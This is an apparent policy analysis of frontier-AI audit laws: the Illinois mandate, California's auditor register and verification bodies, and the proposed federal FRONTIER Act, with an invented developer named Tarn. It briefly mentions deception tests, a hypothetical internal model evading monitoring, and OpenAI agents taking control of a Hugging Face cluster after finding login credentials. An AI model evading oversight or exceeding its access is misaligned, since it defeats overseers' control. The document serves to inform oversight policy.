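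Tarn, the invented developer with the weak biology test, has a framework that covers only public releases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a framework to address how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a frontier model or using it extensively inside the company. An Illinois auditor should therefore report that Tarn's framework leaves out the stronger model its engineers have been using for months. An audit that checked only whether Tarn kept its own promises would miss this omission.

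The biology test would probably pass. Tarn has to describe its thresholds and how it tests for them, but the Act does not fix how hard the questions must be or what score is too high. The auditor can confirm that Tarn reviewed the adequacy of its safeguards before a release without having to decide whether Tarn reached the right answer. The word "substantially" also gives the auditor some discretion, so a committee meeting held a day late need not result in a negative report.

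### Who audits in Illinois, and what the public sees

The developer chooses its auditor within limits set by the Act. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That phrase comes from accounting, which has settled rules for planning audits, gathering evidence and recording the work. An AI auditor can borrow most of these rules, but they don't cover tests of dangerous capabilities. For those, the auditor will have to choose its own methods or accept the developer's.

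The Act also sets specific criteria for independence, some of them financial, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes the main criterion as a ban on any financial interest in the developer. An auditor with shares in OpenAI, for example, could not audit it. The ban cannot sensibly cover the audit fee, since the developer must hire the auditor.

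LegiScan's summary lists access among the subjects the audit provisions regulate. Access matters even for a compliance audit, because an auditor can't assess a company's internal controls using only what the company publishes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists, plus five years. Publication is one of the Act's strengths because researchers and rival auditors will be able to compare reports from different companies. How much they learn will depend on the redactions. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic lost most of its most informative evidence to redaction, and the same could happen to a statutory report.

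Illinois does not approve auditors in advance, keep a list of them or inspect their work. The emergency management agency issues guidance, receives reports and charges its costs to the developers. If a developer hired a weak auditor, the state might not notice until it read the report, and the Attorney General would then have to show that the auditor fell short of the Act's requirements.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must begin filing disclosure statements and reporting incidents. The duties to have a framework and to commission an audit start a year later. A developer that first crosses the revenue threshold after that has 90 days to comply. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have no earlier period of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine, so the first substantial reports may not appear until late 2028, more than two years after the governor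 signed the Act. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then, to find and fix problems early. The advice is sensible, although their firm presumably has a commercial interest in it.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a broader move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. People who favour outside review disagree about whether a legal duty makes the review better. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies left to themselves may test models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law,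 and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

Both effects seem likely, but at different companies. A mandate should help most with a developer that would otherwise give outsiders no access. It could do some harm at a developer that already gives them generous access, if managers there come to regard the statutory audit as enough. Illinois limits this harm by leaving developers free to commission more than the required audit. The developer that would otherwise refuse access is also the more worrying of the two.

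### California: a register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

California's SB 813 does not require anyone who develops or operates an AI system to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. Some reports made California's laws sound like the Illinois Act, and the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point.

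Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It can concern any AI system, so the same register will list auditors of hiring software and auditors of frontier models. The definition probably includes an audit of whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow it. It probably excludes much of METR and Apollo's work. For example, a test of whether a model can deceive its overseers examines the model and may have no direct connection to any control that state law requires.

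From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An applicant must supply its name and contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits against, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information and gives the auditor a number to display in its advertisements.

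Registration resembles a licence in that unregistered audits will be unlawful. However, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the enacted text, does not require applicants to pass an examination or the agency to assess their competence before listing them. The agency must also post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers can use the register to see what an auditor claims about its methods, but they will have to judge those claims themselves.

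The rules on conduct are stricter than the rules on entry:

- An auditor may not take on a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, including a control or process that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
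- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The team must together have the knowledge and skills that the audit requires.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred an auditor from accepting employment with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text is weaker. It lets someone sign a favourable report and start work for the developer immediately afterwards, provided the two sides did not discuss the job beforehand. This is a noticeable gap because AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit evaluator.

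Licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy the rules on independence and conduct by following the standards of their own profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates any violation. This means firms don't have to follow two overlapping codes, and it makes entry easier for those that know a great deal about internal controls but might have to hire people who understand frontier models.

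Every audit report must describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. METR listed such limits voluntarily after its investigation at OpenAI, and readers would have badly misjudged the findings without them. Under California's AB 1405, though, the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company. No one has to publish it or send the state a copy, so the disclosure may never reach anyone outside the company.

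The agency will learn of bad audits mainly through complaints. It must set up a way for people to report misconduct, and auditors may not prevent their employees from reporting violations to the authorities or punish them for doing so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the matter to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their evidence, which investigators can use, for at least ten years.

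### Independent verification organizations in SB 813

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes IVO status as a second, voluntary tier above the compulsory register. At this tier, the agency does judge competence. An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

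The agency must also establish procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO. Grounds include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because a thief could gain a lot by breaking into an organisation that holds several developers' secrets. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding sources.

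Under SB 813, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, the state selects private bodies that propose their own methods. But the bill omits two parts that their argument depends on. The state sets no target for how safe an AI system must be, so the agency can compare the quality of two IVOs' methods but cannot judge whether either makes AI safe enough. Developers also do not have to hire an approved IVO, so one with a reputation for strictness may have fewer clients.

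The bill was originally more ambitious. In an early version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models, and a certified developer would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. This was close to Ball's proposal. Later drafts replaced these organizations with IVOs and created a state commission to oversee them. Legislators then dropped the commission and gave its role to the existing agency. Older accounts of the bill therefore describe powers that the law does not contain, and GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the final text, still describes the abandoned commission.

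The definition of an audit narrowed too. A California Assembly analysis of one intermediate draft shows that a covered audit could have been either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind might have developed into an adequacy assessment, but the enacted definition includes only the compliance check.

This has left the law unclear about what an IVO does. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which check compliance. Yet it selects IVOs for their skill in assessing risk and lets them register without conducting compliance audits. The most useful reading is that an IVO may do broader risk assessments without doing compliance work. The agency could make that clear when it publishes its criteria, after consulting working groups that must include safety experts and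 engineers from competing AI companies.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November recommendations

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved both deadlines forward. Under the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the criteria are due by 1 May 2027 and the register by 1 December 2027. The order did not change the date on which unregistered audits become unlawful, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months.

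The order also called on the agency to consult national experts about stronger laws. The topics included stationing IVOs inside the offices of every large frontier developer and independently verifying developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Other possibilities were a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly, and a wider definition of the incidents developers must report.

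*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The announcement presents "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" as new, but these recommendations are not law.

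CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning these auditors to developers instead of letting companies choose their own. One of the four outside experts was Gillian Hadfield, who supports licensing private regulators.

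A less prominent recommendation is for the state to add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would be an ordinary business cost if audits were compulsory, but if the Legislature adopted it without the mandate, it would tax only developers who volunteered for audits, which could work against the other recommendations.

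Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

### Joining the two halves

Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for IVOs, which could give officials experience of supervising auditors before they decide whether to require audits. Virginia has chosen to study the subject and does not require auditors of AI developers to have a state license.

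A developer could combine Illinois's audit mandate with California's system for approving auditors. California should have published its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, eight months before the Illinois audits begin. If the agency then approved some IVOs quickly, a company such as Anthropic could hire one for its Illinois audit and have the same team check its compliance with SB 53. The laws allow for this, since the Illinois Act has provisions on working alongside other regulatory regimes, and SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication by accepting, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements. But in Illinois a developer could instead use an auditor with no official status, and in California it could decline an audit altogether.

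A duty to be audited is probably more valuable to have first than a register of auditors. Participants in Fathom's workshop blamed weak demand from industry for the slow growth of independent assurance, and a register does little to create demand. Illinois's mandate guarantees auditors at least a few paying clients every year, and the published reports will give outsiders a basis for criticizing poor work. But early audits by unsupervised auditors could set a low standard that later audits follow. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would both require assessments and license the assessors.

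| Measure | Must a developer be audited? | Who may do it? | What does the auditor examine? | Who receives the report? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No legal duty; six companies have promised | Any independent external auditor | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly | A committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; internal standards and, if possible, a board review by 31 January 2027 |
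| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | An independent and competent third party, with no state approval | Compliance with the Act, and the internal controls for it | The developer, the state and, in redacted form, the public | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors only | Controls needed to comply with state law | The developer | Register open by 1 December 2027; unregistered audits unlawful from 1 January 2029 |
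| California SB 813 | No | Any auditor, but only those the state designates have IVO status | Risks of an AI system, by methods the IVO proposes | No general rule | Criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 |
| Connecticut | The measure is a pilot | IVOs in the pilot | – | – | – |
| Virginia | No; the measure is a study | No licensing | – | – | – |

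## Licensing auditors: how the proposed FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would combine Illinois's audit mandate with California's official approval of auditors. Large developers nationwide would have to undergo audits, and the largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party.

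The bill is unlikely to become law in that form. It went to two House committees, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill, and on 19 November she released a summary of the new version but not its text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027. The details below come from the July text unless they concern Trahan's revision.

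### The Great American AI Act

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have required large developers to have a licensed IVO audit them twice a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also covered whistleblower protections, research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and much else.

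The draft's most controversial part was preemption, where federal law overrides state law. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

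The sponsors took seven weeks to rework the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill. They put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of IVOs, a role the draft had given to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They narrowed preemption to third-party auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. They also left out the whistleblower protections.

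### Three tiers of developer

A company's duties depend on its tier, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a third party for a compliance audit every year |
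| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for a continuing adequacy assessment |

The compliance auditor does not need a licence, but it must show that it is competent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the access it reasonably needs but can require it to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and assess the developer's internal controls.

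Unlike the Illinois audit, this one would check whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether it followed the law. The bill requires a framework to cover every frontier model and to explain how the developer decides on internal use. Tarn, the invented developer with the weak biology test, would therefore break the law by leaving its internal model out of its framework, but the compliance auditor could still truthfully report that Tarn had followed the framework.

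An IVO should notice the omission, because its assessment must cover the risks of internal use. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this assessment should be reserved for the top tier because it takes much more work than a compliance audit. That is a good reason to spare small companies the expense, provided the thresholds correctly identify which companies are dangerous.

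### How an IVO would get a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, along with minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. An applicant would then submit a plan with five parts:

1. the tests, measurements and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards
2. how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them
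3. how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
4. any subcontractors it would use
5. the technical qualifications of the people doing the work, including the subcontractors' staff

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an IVO can diagnose a problem but can't make the developer fix it. The Under Secretary would have to interpret "to ensure" loosely, perhaps as requiring a plan good enough to reveal serious problems and identify workable remedies.

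The rules must provide for expert panels, each covering one or more specific risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel of virologists, for example, could advise on whether an applicant's biology tests would show if a model could help a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment. The Under Secretary would still make the decision.

An IVO could hire subcontractors for expertise it lacks. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence, examine the developer's management, and hire a biosecurity group and a team of hackers for the rest. Subcontractors would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. Subcontracting would make it easier for new IVOs to start, but the partner who signs the report may have to vouch for technical work that nobody at the firm fully understands.

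The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, although the very large developers' duty to hire an IVO depends on it. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due by 28 August, and large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first available IVO that day, very large developers would have another year, until 1 March 2029, to hire one. The first adequacy report might not arrive until September 2029.

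### How an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after making any of these findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
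- Changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations, such as submitting reports on time.

Revoking a licence for bad procedure requires evidence of what the IVO did. An official can compare the approved plan with the IVO's files and see, for instance, that the IVO promised to test an unfiltered model but tested only the public version. An IVO that follows its plan is unlikely to lose its licence through such an inspection, even if the plan was poor.

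Under the fourth ground, an IVO could lose its licence because the models it verified were too dangerous, even if it carried out every step of its approved plan. Its only defence is to show that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them. An IVO that missed the problem has no defence, even if every other IVO would have missed it too.

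This penalty is harsh, but it gives an IVO a reason to investigate something worrying that its plan did not anticipate. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets depend on the same kind of penalty, and California's law on IVOs does not include one. The penalty could also encourage defensive reporting. An IVO that lists 80 possible weaknesses is more likely to have mentioned the one that later matters, but the developer will find it harder to tell which ones are urgent.

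It would also be difficult to prove a bad outcome. The bill's test concerns the level of risk, so the Under Secretary could revoke a licence before anyone was hurt. But catastrophes are too rare to show which IVOs do good work, and even a catastrophe would not prove that an IVO did bad work, because one could happen despite good work. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably rely on a serious incident short of a catastrophe, or on a second assessment that contradicted the first.

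### One assessment cycle

Suppose Tarn has become a very large developer and its IVO completes a report on 1 March. The IVO has found that the biology questions are too easy and that the unfiltered internal model can reach too much of the company's network, so it recommends harder questions and tighter limits on access. The IVO must send the report to Tarn and the Under Secretary at the same time, which gives Tarn less opportunity to soften the findings before the government sees them.

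Tarn has until 15 March to describe what it has done or intends to do. Tarn promises harder questions by June but refuses to restrict the model, because its engineers need access to it. The IVO has seven days from receiving the response, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether Tarn's actions are adequate. It concludes that they are not. By 31 March, Tarn must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. The next full report is due by 1 September, or earlier if the IVO thinks the risks justify it.

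The public would learn less than the government. Tarn must publish the IVO's report but not its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response, so readers might learn about the internal model but not that Tarn had refused to restrict it. Tarn also chooses the redactions, though it must justify them. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted to receive the reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. METR had no official to appeal to when Anthropic redacted its most informative evidence.

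A larger weakness is that the July text does not expressly require Tarn to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears in the provisions on licensing IVOs and may apply only to IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Trahan's revision would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

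The IVO must report some problems before September. Suppose it concludes on 10 May that the internal model has learned to evade Tarn's monitoring, which makes one of the March findings invalid. The IVO then has seven days to submit a supplemental report. If it does so on 17 May, Tarn must respond by 24 May, the IVO must give its opinion by 31 May, and Tarn must send its response and the opinion to the government by 7 June. The bill does not require Tarn to publish any of these documents.

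Three weeks is reasonable for redesigning a monitoring system but far too long for responding to an attack in progress. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from finding login credentials to controlling a cluster of machines in about three days. The bill would have to address such an event through other provisions, such as the 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents and for the IVO to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

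The Under Secretary can also order an assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check whether a developer has made corrections, or examine a significant change in risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Under Secretary could have ordered a report on whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, which METR had no mandate to assess. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, and an IVO checking its own finding could easily repeat any mistake it had made.

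A second assessor also needs good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion piece for accountants, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made as events happen. Developers and IVOs would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but developers would not have to record their decisions as they made them. Tarn might therefore have no record from the time of why it gave the internal model so much access.

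### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

IVOs would judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and IVOs to a single public standard. This improves on California's law, but two competent IVOs could apply the standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

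In this invented example, both IVOs expect Tarn's model to provide $20 billion of benefits in a year. They worry most that it might help someone start an epidemic that kills one million people. Both value each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion.

| | IVO A | IVO B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of the epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
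| Expected loss | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Conclusion | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

IVO A might have relied on a trial in which novices using the model made little progress in a laboratory. IVO B might have noticed that the trial lasted only a few weeks and gave the novices no access to specialized biology software. Both judgments are reasonable. Under the bill, the developer chooses its IVO, and there is no record of past AI-assisted epidemics to show which probability is closer.

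They could also disagree about the benefits. If Tarn's previous model already provides $15 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $5 billion. An IVO that counted only this addition would find the model unacceptable even with IVO A's estimate of the risk, if most of the risk was also new. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the total benefit or only the addition. The Under Secretary could settle this in the minimum requirements for assessments, and could set a standard value for a life, but can't supply the correct probability by regulation.

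Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, the test would allow a very useful model to be very dangerous. A model with $200 billion of benefits would pass if its chance of killing a million people were just under 2% a year. The benefits would go largely to the developer and its customers, while most of the people at risk would have had no say.

The test also doesn't depend on whether further precautions would be worthwhile. By IVO A's figures, Tarn's model passes with an expected loss of $10 billion. A $100 million filter that halved the risk would save $5 billion in expected losses, but Tarn could pass without it. The Under Secretary might be able to correct this through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

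Another problem is that the test counts benefits of every kind but only catastrophic risks. Time saved on office work would count in a model's favour, while a series of small frauds or emotional dependence on a chatbot would not count against it. A law on catastrophes can sensibly leave those harms to other laws, but then it is odd to let every ordinary benefit offset the risk of a catastrophe.

### Models and companies the bill could miss

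An IVO can assess a company only if the bill covers that company. The Under Secretary must consider at least every two years whether to raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, but may not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from others, taking account of improvements in algorithms. But such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 0.75 × 10^26 in 2028, which is below the threshold.

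In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted computation as the bill does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be frontier models under the bill. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them or cover them in its framework, and the Secretary could not restrict them under the emergency power.

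Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, and its IVO could comment if the framework left out capable models just below the threshold. A more efficient rival that had never crossed the threshold would have no duties. California at least has to review its definition every year.

King admires the bill but wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the threshold. King would also cover any model that scored high enough on at least one of a set of demanding tests that the Department of Commerce would choose and update. Kaplan's statement greatly strengthens the case for this second change. A lower computing threshold would cover many harmless models along with the efficient, dangerous ones, while a test of ability could tell them apart. The computing threshold would still be useful as an early warning.

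King identifies another gap in the financial thresholds: a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending figures to enter a higher tier. A research company that had spent $12 billion but had no product to sell would remain in the lowest tier, where it would need neither a safety framework nor an IVO. King would move a company into the top tier if it exceeded either figure. This seems right, because an internal model is not safe just because it has no customers, and the change would affect only companies that had already trained a frontier model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) would go further and require audits of every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

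### Supporters, critics and the November revision

The July bill won over several critics of the draft. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects praise from people at nine organisations, none of which develops frontier models. Bullock, one of those quoted, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, expects third-party evaluation to build expertise quickly and reveal how companies use their models internally. Fathom supports the competitive market in verification.

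OpenAI supports some of the same ideas. CBS News reported that one of OpenAI's top executives had endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also favours what he calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws establish a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the Illinois Act. But a company could support audits and consistent rules without wanting the federal government to license its assessors or suspend its models.

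Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would preempt state laws and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is slightly overstated, because any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. But the channel would not cover violations such as a misleading framework, and the bill would not protect the employee from being fired. This would also hinder an IVO, because much of what it needs to know would come from staff.

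AVERI wants states to keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three preempted subjects. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the existing frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new". The bill does not delay preemption, but it would give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so California's duty to publish a framework could lapse for months before the federal one began.

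Trahan's revision would turn preemption into a floor, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. It would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Department of Commerce. A floor would keep a weak federal law from replacing a stronger state one, but someone would have to decide which was stronger. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's legal duties than the proposed federal compliance audit, but the federal one would apply to some companies with too little revenue to fall under the Illinois Act.

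A floor would also remove much of what the bill offers industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which Trahan's version would leave partly in place.

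The midterm elections will give Trahan more allies in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some may want stricter rules than Trahan does. Representative Pramila Jayapal, for instance, has proposed that AI companies obtain federal charters and that high-risk systems be tested in isolated government facilities before release. But Senate Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump, who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, could veto one that passed.

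## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose which IVO to hire. The White House Accord and the Illinois Act also leave the choice to the developer. An auditor that displeases its client could therefore lose the work to a competitor, even if every auditor is competent.

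### Four parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends partly on whether its income is unaffected by what it reports, and on whether someone other than the developer selects it and decides whether to replace it. It also depends on whether its staff have recently worked for the developer or hope to work there, and on who controls what the auditor may see, whom it may question and what it may publish.

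An auditor can have some of these without the others. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI invited it, supplied the records and could redact the report. A group that tests public chatbots with its own money owes the developer nothing, but it can't see anything the company keeps private. A government inspector with a fixed salary and a legal right to enter a developer's building might still soften a report in the hope of getting a much better-paid job with that developer.

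OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators are similarly mixed. Apollo Research may publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI will select the employees whom Apollo may question, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team, and Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but the article draws heavily on announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is a problem because an auditor most needs to meet the engineer who objected to a launch, and a manager may be reluctant to suggest that person. OpenAI may still have an innocent reason to choose them, since it knows which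 engineer built which system.

Employees must also feel free to talk to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, auditors will learn less from interviews, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

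A company can influence even an evaluator that takes no fee, because the evaluator needs the company to give it access. A non-profit needs access to do the work that attracts its donors and staff. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with companies.

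### Why competition could make auditors lenient

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to improve their methods. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that competition will weaken them, because an IVO needs repeat business from the developers it certifies and so has a reason to grade leniently. A developer that shops around will find a lenient IVO, and stricter IVOs will lose work until they relax their standards or leave the market. The pressure to be lenient grows if a pass also protects the developer from lawsuits.

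Letting a developer choose its auditor can make an undeserved pass more likely even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose five honest auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving Tarn's unsafe framework, and their errors are independent. If a public official picks one auditor at random, Tarn has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass. If Tarn can sound out all five without influencing their opinions and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), because it needs only one of them to approve the framework.

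Supporters of IVOs reply that a lenient auditor would risk its licence and its reputation. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield expect independent verification to become a trusted signal, as a financial audit is for a public company (*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, 2026). If it does, AI companies would have little reason to hire an auditor known to approve everything.

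Weil accepts that these fears give auditors some reason to be rigorous but expects pressure from developers to outweigh them. To use the threat of revocation well, a government would need enough expertise to second-guess the auditors' technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that a government with both would have much less reason to outsource the work. This last step goes too far, because checking a sample of the auditors' work takes less effort than doing all of it, though this reply depends on the government actually checking.

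### Credit ratings before 2008

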